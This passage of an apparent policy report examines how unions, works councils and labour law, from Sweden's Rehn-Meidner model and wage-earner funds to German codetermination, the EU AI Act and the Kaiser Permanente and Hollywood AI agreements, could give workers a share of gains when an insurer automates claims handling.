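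There is less evidence on services, and it differs from the evidence on factories. In France, worker directors reduced departures in production companies by between 1.8 and 10 percentage points, depending on the method, but had no significant effect on departures in services. By one estimate, wages rose by 3.9% in services, while the corresponding effect in manufacturing was negligible. This is only one of several estimates, so it is weak support for the idea that office workers could trade job security for pay. The French definition of production also includes transport and information technology, so the comparison isn't strictly between factories and offices.

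Councils may also be less receptive to office AI. The German councils that were associated with more digital equipment were in workplaces with heavy physical work, where machines can make a job less exhausting. Office workers such as claims handlers do not have that reason to want AI, although they might be glad to hand over their most repetitive files.

The factory results suggest one reason councils could matter more for AI. Councils made the most difference where employers could easily replace their workers, and AI could make many office workers easy to replace at once. But none of the German plants faced a technology that reduced demand for the same occupation at every employer in the country. If the factory estimate applied unchanged, a works council at the insurer would keep about 40 more of the 1,000 claims handlers in their jobs, and nearly 300 of the 333 threatened posts would still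 be cut.

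## What wage bargaining did with earlier productivity gains

Unions that bargain for a whole industry or country have more power over pay than works councils do. From the 1950s, Swedish unions used that power to move workers out of outdated firms and into modern ones. In the United States, car workers won a yearly raise linked to national productivity, and West Coast dockworkers gave up their work rules in return for a fund and a guaranteed income.

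### One wage for the same work

Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at the Swedish union confederation LO, wanted full employment and fast growth without inflation or large pay gaps. As Erixon (2013) describes their model, unions would demand equal pay for equal jobs, however profitable the employer. The government would use taxes, mainly on consumer goods, to control inflation and hold down profits. Some firms would be unable to afford the common wage, so the government would also pay for retraining and help people move to where the vacancies were.

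Suppose three firms each employ 100 people in the same job. After paying for materials and equipment, the weakest firm earns 50,000 euros a year per worker, the middle one 70,000 and the strongest 100,000. If each firm's union bargains alone and wins 80% of that, pay ranges from 40,000 to 80,000 euros. A national agreement then sets pay at 60,000 for everyone. The weakest firm would lose 10,000 euros on every worker, so it closes, and its staff look for work at the strongest firm.

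| Millions of euros a year | Separate bargaining | Common wage, all 100 find new jobs | Common wage, only 50 find new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Wages | 17.6 | 18 | 15 |
| Profit | 4.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Labour share | 80% | 67% | 68% |

If all the displaced workers find new jobs, the three firms' combined output rises by 23%, and average pay rises slightly, from about 58,700 to 60,000 euros. Profit doubles because the strongest firm pays 20,000 euros less per worker and has twice as many workers. If only half of the displaced workers find jobs, output does not rise and total wages fall by 2.6 million euros. The model therefore depends on retraining and on the strongest firm's ability to expand.

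Swedish employers didn't object to the common wage. As Westerberg explains in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (2022), it stopped them from outbidding each other for scarce workers.

An insurer that adopted good AI early would resemble the strongest firm. A common wage would put pressure on rivals with older systems, so this kind of bargaining could speed up the spread of AI. But if the insurer can take over its rivals' customers without hiring their claims handlers, the result is closer to the last column of the table.

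### How wage restraint can raise investment

In *The Scandinavian model*, Barth, Moene and Willumsen (2014) present a more formal version of Rehn and Meidner's idea. They build on earlier work by Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein to show why holding back pay at the best firms could raise average pay. They start from Scandinavia's two-level bargaining, in which national negotiators agree on a basic wage and local unions then negotiate a supplement. In Norway, the supplements make up roughly half of all pay growth.

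Local unions can't strike over the supplement, because a "peace clause" bans strikes and lockouts while the national agreement is in force. They can still work to rule, which means following every instruction so pedantically that output falls. In a simplified version of the model, this gives a wage of:

w = q + α × ξ × f

Here *q* is the basic wage, *f* is what a worker produces at that firm, α is the local union's bargaining power and ξ is the share of output the union can disrupt. Suppose α is 50%. If local unions could stop all work, a worker who produces 100,000 euros would get a supplement of 50,000, and one who produces 70,000 would get 35,000. If working to rule cuts the firm's output by only a fifth, the supplements are 10,000 and 7,000.

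A company planning a new plant can then expect to lose a tenth of its output to local bargaining instead of half. This reduces the hold-up problem, so more companies build modern plants. They compete for staff, which pushes up the basic wage until the oldest plants have to close. Each plant costs less in wages over its lifetime, but average pay in the country rises because more people work in productive plants.

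Employers and the lowest-paid workers gain most. Workers at the best firms may lose, since their supplement can fall by more than the basic wage rises. Barth and colleagues call the policy's supporters a coalition of "the ends against the middle".

This argument works best when similar workers earn different amounts because of where they work. Narrowing the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers is more likely to be inefficient, because firms that make less use of skilled workers can then afford to hire them. In the model, skilled workers' lower pay also makes new plants so profitable that firms build too many. Barth and colleagues think the loss from misplaced workers can be small.

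### Evidence from Scandinavia

Bargaining narrowed pay gaps. The gaps between industries for comparable workers were between a quarter and two-fifths as large in Norway and Sweden as in the United States. Barth and colleagues also cite a study from around 1990 that tested whether Sweden's pay gaps were narrower because Swedes were more alike than Americans. Workers near the top of the pay scale earned about twice as much an hour as those near the bottom in Sweden, but more than five times as much among Americans of Swedish descent.

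The evidence on productivity is less direct. If a common wage drives out weak firms, the survivors should be more similar. In 1997, a Norwegian firm near the top of its industry was about 2.2 times as productive as one near the bottom, compared with about 3.3 times in the United States. The Norwegian figures are for companies and the American ones for individual plants, but Barth and colleagues still found a smaller gap in Norway when they estimated plant figures. Sweden also had more turnover, with new workplaces accounting for 6.5% of employment, compared with 4.9% in the United States.

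Between 1930 and 2010, output per person grew sixfold in Sweden and slightly more in Norway, excluding oil. It grew 4.9-fold in the United States, but only 4.4-fold in Denmark, which had coordinated bargaining like Sweden and Norway. Perraton (2018) concludes that wage compression appears to have promoted productivity growth in the Nordic countries. *Employment as a Price or a Prize of Equality* (Barth and Moene, 2012) finds that countries with smaller pay gaps tend to have higher employment.

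These comparisons are between countries that also differ in schooling, taxes and trade, so they can't show how much bargaining contributed. But they do make it hard to argue that centralized bargaining must reduce investment or employment. Sweden's model didn't work entirely as its designers intended, and *The Swedish Model* (Turner, 1986) was already looking for explanations.

### Is more centralization always better?

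In 1988, Lars Calmfors and John Driffill argued that wage restraint is strongest when bargaining is either very local or fully national, and weakest in between. If the union at one insurer wins a large raise, the insurer has to charge more than its rivals and loses customers, so the union has reason to hold back. If one union wins that raise across the whole insurance industry, all premiums rise together and customers can't avoid the increase by switching. Few insurance jobs are at risk, and people outside the industry bear most of the cost. A national confederation has reason to hold back because its own members would pay the higher premiums.

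Barth and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the workers who bargain together can replace each other or complement each other. Claims handlers at rival insurers can replace each other, so they gain bargaining power by acting together. Insurance staff, builders and nurses depend on each other's work, so a raise for one group increases the others' cost of living. Scandinavian unions coordinated across such groups, which moderated their wage demands.

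On this view, the sectoral bargaining that many American supporters favour would be the worst level for jobs and prices. The argument is weaker for industries that face foreign competition, because their customers can buy abroad. David Soskice objected in 1990 that coordination matters more than the level at which negotiators formally sign agreements. Sweden fits that objection fairly well because it returned to coordinated bargaining after 1997 with a less formal central structure. Its wage model is still meant to keep exporters competitive, and Pareliussen notes that the model depends on a highly skilled workforce.

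Both sides of this dispute treat wage restraint as a success. But restraint solves only part of the problem for anyone who wants workers to share the gains from AI, because it also produced the 9 million euros of profit in the three-firm example.

### From excess profits to wage-earner funds

Swedish unions had noticed the same problem by 1971. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, explains that when workers at successful companies accepted less than their employer could pay, the difference raised their own company's profits rather than reaching low-paid workers elsewhere.

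Under the original model, governments were to tax the excess away, but they never applied the model consistently. Westerberg adds that the excess was smaller in practice than in theory, because companies short of staff raised pay locally.

LO asked Meidner for a solution that wouldn't harm employment or investment, or create new pay gaps between employees. The last condition ruled out bonuses paid only to workers at profitable companies, like those that Korean unions now seek. Meidner also wanted to reduce the concentration of wealth and give employees more influence over the economy. Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) dates the plan to 27 August 1975, when Meidner presented it with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond.

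Under the version that LO endorsed in 1976, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would give union-controlled funds new shares worth 10–20% of their profit each year. The companies would keep their cash and could still invest it. The transfer would come from existing shareholders, whose stakes would shrink every year.

If a company's yearly profit is a fraction *r* of its market value and it hands over a fraction *h* of that profit in shares, the original owners' stake after *t* years is:

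(1 − h × r)^t

With *h* at 20% and *r* at 10%, the stake shrinks by 2% a year and drops below half after 35 years. If *r* is 15%, it takes 23 years. Both figures fit the 20–35 years that New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives for the funds to gain majority ownership of Swedish capital. Meidner wanted that result, and told a union magazine that the aim was to take away the old owners' power.

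### What Sweden enacted and then abolished

The leaders of the Social Democratic Party, LO's political ally, thought the plan was too radical. They reworked it several times before passing a law in 1983.

| | Plan of 1976 | Law of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| How the funds get shares | Companies issue new ones to them | The funds buy them on the market |
| Who pays | Existing shareholders | A 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor and a payroll fee of 0.2% |
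| Limit on ownership | None | 8% of the votes in a listed company for each fund |
| Duration | Permanent | New money only until 1990 |

Five regional funds opened in 1984, each with union representatives in seven of its nine board seats. By the end of 1991 they were worth 20.1 billion kronor and together owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock market. Each fund could pass half its votes in a company to the local union, up to 4% of the company's total votes. When one fund wanted to nominate an outside candidate for the board of the clothing company H&M, the majority owner refused.

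As investments, the funds did slightly worse than the stock market. Sweden's audit office calculated that they would have been worth 20% more if they had bought bonds. Pontusson and Kuruvilla, in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, judge the finances more favorably, finding that the funds generally met their targets. But they agree that the funds were too small and short-lived to do much for wage solidarity or workers' influence.

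Employers treated the funds as a threat to private ownership. On 4 October 1983, at least 75,000 people marched against them in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. A centre-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election. It transferred their assets to research foundations and public venture capital funds, partly to make it impossible for the Social Democrats to bring the old funds back.

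The employers' campaign probably hurt the funds' popularity. Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition rose from 38% to 57% of the public, and support fell from 27% to 15%. But the Social Democrats won the elections of 1982 and 1985, and voters ranked the issue sixth and then sixteenth in importance. New Politics blames the unions' centralization more than their opponents. Some scholars likewise criticised the original plan for giving power to union officials instead of employees.

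Senator Sanders's proposed AI fund would improve on Meidner's in this respect, because it promises each person a dividend. But it would share the other weakness, since owners who expect to lose control would still have strong reason to fight the fund until a government friendlier to them abolished it.

### Help for people who lose their jobs

Swedish unions and employers have been more successful at helping laid-off workers. They jointly run job security councils, which give people advice, training and help with finding work, often from the moment they receive notice. SNS's *Between Jobs* (2015) reports that collective agreements give most Swedish employees access to this support if they are laid off for lack of work. The support supplements unemployment benefits and the public employment service.

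According to the OECD's *Back to Work*, Sweden has been relatively successful at limiting the harm from displacement, mainly because unions and employers share responsibility for doing so. About 2.1% of workers with at least a year in their job lose it involuntarily each year. More than 85% find another within a year, the highest rate the OECD found among its members. Older and less-educated workers still lose the most from displacement.

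The largest council, TRR, serves white-collar workers at private companies. Eurofound, an EU research agency, reports that 74% of the people it helped between 1990 and 2009 found a job or another solution, such as higher education. By 2019, nine out of ten active job seekers found work, began studies or became self-employed within seven months. These figures don't measure the council's effect, because many of its clients would have found a job without help. They also don't cover how well the new jobs paid.

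Workers partly pay for the councils, because negotiators count the contributions, about 0.3% of payroll, as part of the yearly wage increase, according to TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*. If about 2.1% of staff lose their jobs each year, the contributions provide roughly 14% of a year's pay for each person laid off, or 8,600 euros for a claims handler who earned 60,000. But if every insurer cut a third of its claims staff in the same year, the contributions for claims staff would provide only about 540 euros per person laid off.

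The councils therefore work like insurance against ordinary layoffs, but AI could cause unusual ones. SNS (2023) finds that job losses do the most damage when a layoff is large relative to the local labour market. It recommends closer cooperation between the councils and the public employment service, and support that starts when people receive notice. Since October 2022, TRR has also advised people who still have jobs on further study, which could help claims handlers leave before their work disappears.

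### A productivity raise at General Motors

After the Second World War, the United Auto Workers (UAW) wanted to negotiate over General Motors' prices and profits as well as its wages. GM refused, but in 1948 it offered a formula that would raise pay every year without a new dispute. The UAW accepted and gave up most strikes for two years.

According to *The Problem of Productivity* (Milner, 2018), GM estimated that national output per hour grew by 2% a year, so the formula raised the average wage of $1.49 by 3 cents annually. A separate clause added a cent whenever the consumer price index rose by 1.14 points, so that inflation wouldn't cancel the raise.

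GM tied raises to national productivity because it assumed that its own was growing faster. If a company's output per hour rises by 4% a year and real pay by 2%, then after ten years output per hour is up 48% and pay 22%, and a labour share that started at 60% has fallen to about 49%. The formula keeps the labour share stable in a company with average productivity growth, but lets it fall in one that automates quickly.

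The union won more than the formula provided. In 1950, the two sides signed a five-year contract known as the Treaty of Detroit, which increased the yearly raise to 2.5% and added a pension plan and better insurance. Between 1948 and 1958, hourly pay and benefits at GM rose by about 90 cents after inflation. Milner calculates that the formula accounted for 52.5 cents and that the other 37.5 cents were the price GM paid for labour peace. GM's real labour costs per hour grew by about 4.3% a year, while productivity in the wider economy grew by 2.7%.

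GM could afford the raises because its productivity grew unusually fast. Car prices, adjusted for quality, held steady after 1951, so customers didn't pay for most of them.

Other large companies copied GM's long contracts, and by 1957 about five million American workers had a future raise written into their agreement. But few of their employers used the productivity formula. In a survey of the 1955–56 negotiations, only a quarter of company labour-relations departments used any productivity statistics.

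Workers across the country shared in productivity growth during these years. *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America* (Levy and Temin, 2007) divides the median full-time worker's pay and benefits by output per worker. The ratio was fairly steady from 1950 to the late 1970s. It then fell from 0.60 in 1980 to 0.43 in 2005, as productivity rose 67% and median pay and benefits rose only 19%.

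Levy and Temin attribute the stable years to unions and the Treaty of Detroit, along with progressive taxes and a high minimum wage. Many economists blame the later decline on technology that favours educated workers, but this doesn't easily explain why pay for men with only a bachelor's degree also fell behind productivity, and did so earlier than pay for men who left education after high school. But union contracts, taxes and the minimum wage changed at around the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the ratio of pay to productivity how much the contracts mattered.

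The formula also didn't protect future workers. In 1979, Chrysler cancelled raises it had already promised because the federal government made that a condition of its loan guarantees, according to MotorCities. GM and Ford later made their own demands. New hires now start on lower pay than established staff. Under GM's 2023 contract, they earn 70% of the full wage in their first year and reach 100% in their fourth, according to WardsAuto's *Proposed GM Contract Extends Union Protections*.

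### Selling work rules on the docks

West Coast dockworkers had rules that limited the size of each load, required large crews and sometimes made them handle the same cargo twice. In 1960, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), agreed to give up most of these rules. Employers gained the right to use labour-saving machines and to order only the workers they needed, as long as they kept the work safe and didn't overwork anyone.

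The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out what the workers got in return. Employers had already paid $1.5 million into a fund, and they added $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed workers a minimum number of paid hours a week and paid for other benefits, including early retirement.

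Several conditions protected the employers. The guarantee applied only if machines or the new rules reduced the available work, not if trade declined. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day, about one day's contribution to the fund.

This is close to the contract that would, in theory, prevent hold-up. Both sides agreed on a price before employers bought most of the machines, so the companies knew that the ILWU wouldn't demand a larger share halfway through. But dockworkers would get no more than the fixed sum if mechanization saved more than they expected.

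The early gains didn't all come from machines. Air Freight News (2023) describes union complaints that employers were saving money by making people work harder, and in 1963 the ILWU demanded more machinery. Meanwhile, trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, so there was plenty of work. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the fund still had $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966. The union paid $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time dockworkers, and the next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours a week.

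Only workers who were fully registered in 1960 qualified for the guarantee. Workers not yet fully registered gave up the same work rules without getting the same protection, and those who joined later found fewer jobs than there would have been under the old rules.

Containers then made the 1960 bargain inadequate, because much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo could move from the docks to warehouses, where other workers did it. The dispute over this work led to a 134-day strike in 1971–72, the longest dock strike in American history until then, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974).

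The settlement restored a pay guarantee of 36 hours a week for fully registered "Class A" workers and 18 hours for "Class B" workers. It also required employers to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that non-ILWU workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge struck down the tax within months. The 1973 contract allowed the registered workforce to shrink only when people left or retired, which again helped existing workers more than those who might have been hired later.

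The 1960 agreement nevertheless made it easier for West Coast ports to modernise. This and growing trade with Asia helped them benefit more from containers than East and Gulf Coast ports, where unions resisted automation. In a letter defending an automation project in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited the agreement as a precedent and noted that more recent contracts allow automation.

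### Growth, full employment and capital that stayed

Fast growth made these bargains cheaper for employers to keep. GM could pay its workers more than the formula required because it was selling more cars with less labour, and West Coast employers rarely had to pay for idle dockworkers because cargo was increasing. An insurer with a steady number of claims does not have this growth to help cover the cost of a similar bargain.

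The Swedish model needed full employment even more, since it deliberately closed weak firms. Its designers aimed for open unemployment below 3%. In the second half of the 1970s, steel, shipbuilding and textiles declined together after nominal wages had risen by 40% in two years. Governments then subsidised or took over failing companies instead of letting them close. So many people were looking for work at once that closing a weak firm no longer guaranteed its workers would move to a better one.

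Strong organisations on both sides were also important. Barth and colleagues cite figures showing that about 75% of employees in Sweden belonged to a union and collective agreements covered around 93%, so few employers could undercut the common wage. The Pacific Maritime Association could similarly negotiate for ports along the whole coast. Employers also had to want central bargaining, because they could leave whenever it stopped benefiting them. Swedish employers left after years of conflict over strikes, codetermination and the wage-earner funds, according to Carleton College's *The Erosion of the Rehn-Meidner Model*.

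Finally, some employers had little choice but to bargain. A port has to handle cargo where the ships arrive, and Milner notes that carmakers and steel companies remained tied to unionised parts of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic for decades. Textile, food and consumer electronics companies could move much more easily to low-wage regions without unions, and many did. An insurer's claims department is more like a textile company than a port, because software can process claims from anywhere.

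## Whether bargaining rights reach the decision to deploy AI

West Coast dockworkers could sell their work rules in 1960 because employers needed the union's consent to drop them. Insurance claims handlers have nothing similar to sell unless a law or a contract gives them a say before their employer installs AI software. If they may negotiate only over the consequences, then by the time talks begin the insurer has already chosen the system, signed with the vendor and decided how many jobs to cut.

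German law gives workers more influence over the decision to deploy AI than American law or the EU's AI Act does. But all three apply more clearly to software that monitors workers than to software that replaces them.

### German law, from the first plan to the layoffs

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils different rights at each stage of an AI project.

| Stage | What the works council can demand | What it can stop |
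|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information and consultation | Nothing |
| Assessment | An outside AI expert, whom the employer pays | Nothing |
| Introducing a system that can monitor staff | Co-decision | The launch, until both sides agree or a conciliation board rules |
| Using AI to draw up criteria for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Approval of the criteria | The criteria, until both sides agree or the board rules |
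| Changing jobs so much that workers' skills no longer suffice | Co-decision on training | Nothing, but it can obtain the training |
| Major restructuring | Talks about the plan, and compensation | The layoffs, for a limited time at most |

The insurer must tell the council about its AI plans early enough for the council's objections to influence them. Parliament added an explicit mention of AI to this rule in 2021. The insurer has to listen to the objections, but it can then proceed with its plans unchanged. If it tells the council nothing, it risks a fine of up to 10,000 euros, about as much as the AI system would save in six hours.

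A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert. Since 2021, the law has presumed this need whenever a council has to assess AI, although the council and the employer must still agree on who the expert is and on the fee. However, IG Metall's Detlef Gerst notes in a presentation on codetermination that councils rarely have enough time or information to deal with AI, and that the gaps are largest in small workplaces.

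The strongest right is co-decision over monitoring technology. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this right covers any system capable of monitoring employees, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Much office software qualifies, because it records who did what and when. If an employer introduces such a system without the council's agreement, the council can obtain a court order against the employer. But the conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, can overrule the council, so the council can delay a system but can't block it permanently.

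The negotiations mostly concern what data the system records, who may see it and whether managers may use it to discipline someone. An agreement could hide every handler's error rate from their manager and still leave all 333 job cuts in place.

In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own private accounts. The court reasoned that the employer couldn't see what staff typed and so couldn't monitor them. It also treated the company's guidelines for using ChatGPT as instructions about how to do the work, which a council has no right to co-decide.

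This legal basis may weaken as automation advances. A system that drafts letters for a claims handler usually records what the handler does with the drafts, so the council can delay it. But a system that settles claims without a handler may not record anyone's performance.

### What a social plan costs

If the insurer wants to cut 333 of its 1,000 claims jobs, it must negotiate two documents with the council. The first is a "reconciliation of interests", which covers whether, when and how the restructuring happens. The insurer must seriously try to reach an agreement, but the conciliation board can't impose one. An insurer that skips this step owes compensation to the people it dismisses, usually up to a year's pay. Courts disagree about whether a council can also have the dismissals stopped until negotiations end.

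The second document is the social plan, which compensates workers for their losses. Here the board can impose the terms. Negotiators often start from half a month's pay for each year of service. For handlers who have worked there for 12 years and earn 4,000 euros a month before tax, that is 24,000 euros each, or 8 million euros in total. The good AI system saves the insurer that much in a little over six months.

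Such a plan may cost too little to discourage so-so automation. Spread over five years, it costs the insurer 1.6 million euros a year. The mediocre AI system in the earlier example saved 2 million a year before severance pay, so it would still be worth buying. If the plan paid a full month's wages for each year of service, it would cost 3.2 million a year, and the insurer would not buy the system.

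The social plan compensates for losses and doesn't divide the gain, although the board has to consider what the company can afford. If the software saved twice as much, the dismissed handlers wouldn't automatically receive twice the compensation. The insurer can avoid the cost, as with other severance pay, by cutting posts only as people leave.

### Agreement on AI, but not on codetermination

German unions and employers agree that the country needs AI. IG Metall's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for works councils, describes AI as necessary to strengthen Germany as a business location. But the union confederation DGB and the employers' confederation BDA still disagreed about codetermination when they reached their joint position in December 2026, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*.

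Unions and employers had been far apart since at least February. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) argues that AI will benefit workers and society only with clear new rules, including rules on codetermination. BDA's *Positionspapier zu KI und algorithmischem Management am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), from the same month, calls instead for simpler rules and more retraining. dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports that IG Metall also rejected the employers' September proposals on works councils.

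The joint paper suggests that the two sides can discuss AI policy productively without settling who decides. A shared statement about AI's potential does not change a works council's legal rights.

Works councils and employers are working out general agreements on AI so that they don't have to negotiate every tool from scratch. They can draw on *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, or on the *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), an annotated model agreement from HUMAINE, a publicly funded research centre in Bochum. But Ernesto Klengel, who directs the labour law institute of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that although works councils are doing their best to limit AI's risks, standards above company level will be indispensable.

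### What the EU's AI Act adds

BDA wants the EU to delete the AI Act's duty to inform staff, which covers workers' representatives as well as the workers on whom an employer uses a "high-risk" system. The duty doesn't require employers to consult anyone or change their plans.

The list of high-risk AI systems at work includes those that select job applicants, influence promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour, or evaluate performance, but a listed system counts as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (DGB, 2024).

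The insurer would therefore have to tell its claims handlers about software that ranks them, but generally not about software that does their job. If it used AI to choose which 333 people to dismiss, the Act would cover that choice but not the decision to cut 333 posts.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and most of its other rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including the duty to inform workers, until as late as December 2027. The Act lets member states keep laws that protect workers better, so German works councils lose none of their rights.

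### Mandatory and permissive subjects in the United States

Most of an American union's power over AI depends on whether the decision to deploy it is a mandatory or a permissive subject of bargaining. An employer can't change a mandatory subject until it reaches an agreement or a deadlock with the union, and the union may strike over it. All other lawful topics are permissive. The two sides may choose to discuss them, but neither may hold up a contract to get its way on them.

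The US Supreme Court hasn't settled whether employers must bargain over the decision to automate. In 1964, it ruled that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's staff. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but wrote separately that decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control" should remain with management, and he mentioned investment in labour-saving machinery as a decision that can cost jobs. In 1981, the Court ruled that an employer closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain over the effects on its workers but not over the closure itself, and it expressly left the question of automation open.

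An insurer's lawyers can argue that buying AI resembles the investment decisions Stewart had in mind, while the union can argue that renting software to do the same claims work resembles hiring a contractor. The union's argument seems stronger when the insurer keeps the same business and pays someone else to do part of it, but a union could wait years for a court to confirm that.

The duty to bargain over monitoring is better established. In 1997, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers must bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. Employers must also bargain over the effects of automation, such as severance pay and transfers. But nobody can impose a settlement comparable to a German social plan, and after a deadlock the employer can put its final offer into effect. Many union contracts contain a management-rights clause that may leave decisions about technology to the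 employer.

For the insurer's claims software, the three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Germany, with a works council | EU AI Act | United States, with a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the insurer tell workers before it decides? | Yes | Only before using high-risk systems on them | Depends on the contract and on whether it must bargain over the decision |
| Can workers delay the software? | Yes, if it can monitor them | No | Unclear for automation, yes for monitoring |
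| Can workers insist on compensation for lost jobs? | Yes, through a social plan | No | They can bargain and strike for it |

### How many agreements mention AI

Unions can negotiate for more than the law requires, but many haven't reached an agreement on AI. The service-sector union federation UNI Europa surveyed 148 of its member unions in 32 countries for a study published in 2024. According to WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), 20% had collective agreements that addressed AI, and 42% were negotiating on it. If all 148 answered the question, about 30 unions had an agreement.

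These percentages count each union equally, regardless of size, and don't show how strong the agreements are. The unions' most common priorities were data protection, privacy, automated decisions and the right to challenge them. Yet Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation involved in the project, says that many agreements still lack the right to challenge automated decisions, training on AI tools and access to outside data experts.

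A second round of research in 2025 found many more agreements, especially in Spain and Italy. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa attributes the Spanish increase to a national framework that requires new collective agreements to include provisions on AI or digitalisation. Italian agreements in contact centres set rules for individual tools, such as chatbots and scheduling algorithms. It is easier to tell when an employer has broken these rules than when it has broken a general promise to consult workers. Philipp warns that a good agreement is worthless if management ignores it. WageIndicator also reports that unions in Central and Eastern Europe often have more urgent problems than AI.

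*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of union members about their experience with contract clauses on those two subjects. Both concern how employers use software to manage staff, so the survey provides little evidence on whether unions have won a share of the savings when software takes over the work itself.

### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

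Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer and hospital operator, has negotiated one of the most detailed union agreements on AI. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is a firsthand account of the talks.

The two sides set up a separate negotiating group on AI, with 17 representatives from each side. It met six times between May and August 2025, for a total of more than 150 hours. The members heard from doctors and technology experts and began by explaining what each side needed instead of exchanging demands. Kochan and colleagues argue that this method helped the negotiators address subjects on which employers have no duty to bargain.

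The hardest question was when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a role from "inception", when the company decides which problem it wants technology to solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was after the company had chosen a product, when it starts planning implementation. They worried about confidentiality and speed, and one warned that the word "inception" would lead to many formal complaints, because ideas for new tools come from all over the organisation. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, but managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

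Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) contains the resulting compromise. Employees' input will become part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. A national task force of five union and five management members will discuss AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It can recommend changes and identify training needs but can't block a project. Kaiser's more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers will receive innovation training and suggest uses for AI.

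Kaiser must also inform the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but the agreement doesn't limit that monitoring. According to a drafting note, the negotiators decided to move hiring, performance evaluation and discipline out of the section on ethics, and the task force "may" now discuss them. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's statement of shared values doesn't establish clear, enforceable protections.

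One of the observers, Kochan, had recommended before the talks both the separate negotiating group and a framework for involving workers that influenced the final text. The observers had no access to management's private meetings, and both sides could comment on a draft of the study. The observers' view that the agreement is a landmark therefore deserves some caution, but their access to the talks makes their criticisms more credible. They note, for example, that few of the managers in the group decided which technologies Kaiser would buy.

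### Why Kaiser's workers could discuss AI calmly

The negotiating group spent little time on job losses because an older agreement already covered them. Early in their partnership, which began in 1997, Kaiser and its unions agreed on protections against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology, and these remain in force. With these protections, workers have much less reason to hide what they know from a company that wants to automate, which may help explain why the unions were willing to suggest uses for AI. An insurer that copied the task force without the protections might get much less cooperation.

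The partnership didn't prevent a bitter dispute over pay. The Alliance's unions went on strike for five days in October 2025, and one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, struck again for four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser then ended national negotiations and dealt with each union separately. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5% raise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October.

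The AI agreement survived as an addendum to each local contract. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that members had ratified 52 of these contracts. The change might even make some terms easier to enforce. OFNHP (2026), one of the unions, told its members that having more terms in the local contract would let them file grievances when Kaiser broke those terms. But members can file a grievance only over a specific promise, and most of the AI agreement describes discussions and recommendations. In the strikes, workers with considerable power to disrupt hospitals used it over pay, after both sides had settled the AI terms.

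### Hollywood's contracts of 2023

After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's film and television writers won firmer rules that bind all the major studios. Studios can't require a writer to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they hand over was generated by AI. If a writer turns an AI-generated text into a script, the studio can't use that text to reduce the writer's pay or credit.

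The contract didn't ban studios from using AI or give writers a percentage of what the studios save by using it. It also left open whether studios may train AI on writers' work, and the union reserved the right to argue that they may not.

Film and television actors went on strike in the same year and won rules on digital replicas. A studio needs an actor's consent to create one. If it uses a replica made during a production in place of the actor, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. Video game performers won similar protections in July 2025, after a strike of almost a year. Their contract requires consent and disclosure when companies use AI replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent during a strike so employers can't use the replicas to continue production without them.

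This last right addresses the fear that AI will make strikes ineffective. But a performer's voice and likeness are unusually easy to protect because the replica is recognisably theirs. An insurer, by contrast, can train software on thousands of claims handlers' old files, and no individual handler could remove their contribution.

### What new tripartite forums can do

Some governments are bringing unions and employers together to discuss AI nationally. One example is Australia's AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, created in 2026. Such a forum can help the three sides agree on guidance or new legislation, but it doesn't by itself give workers a say over a particular system.

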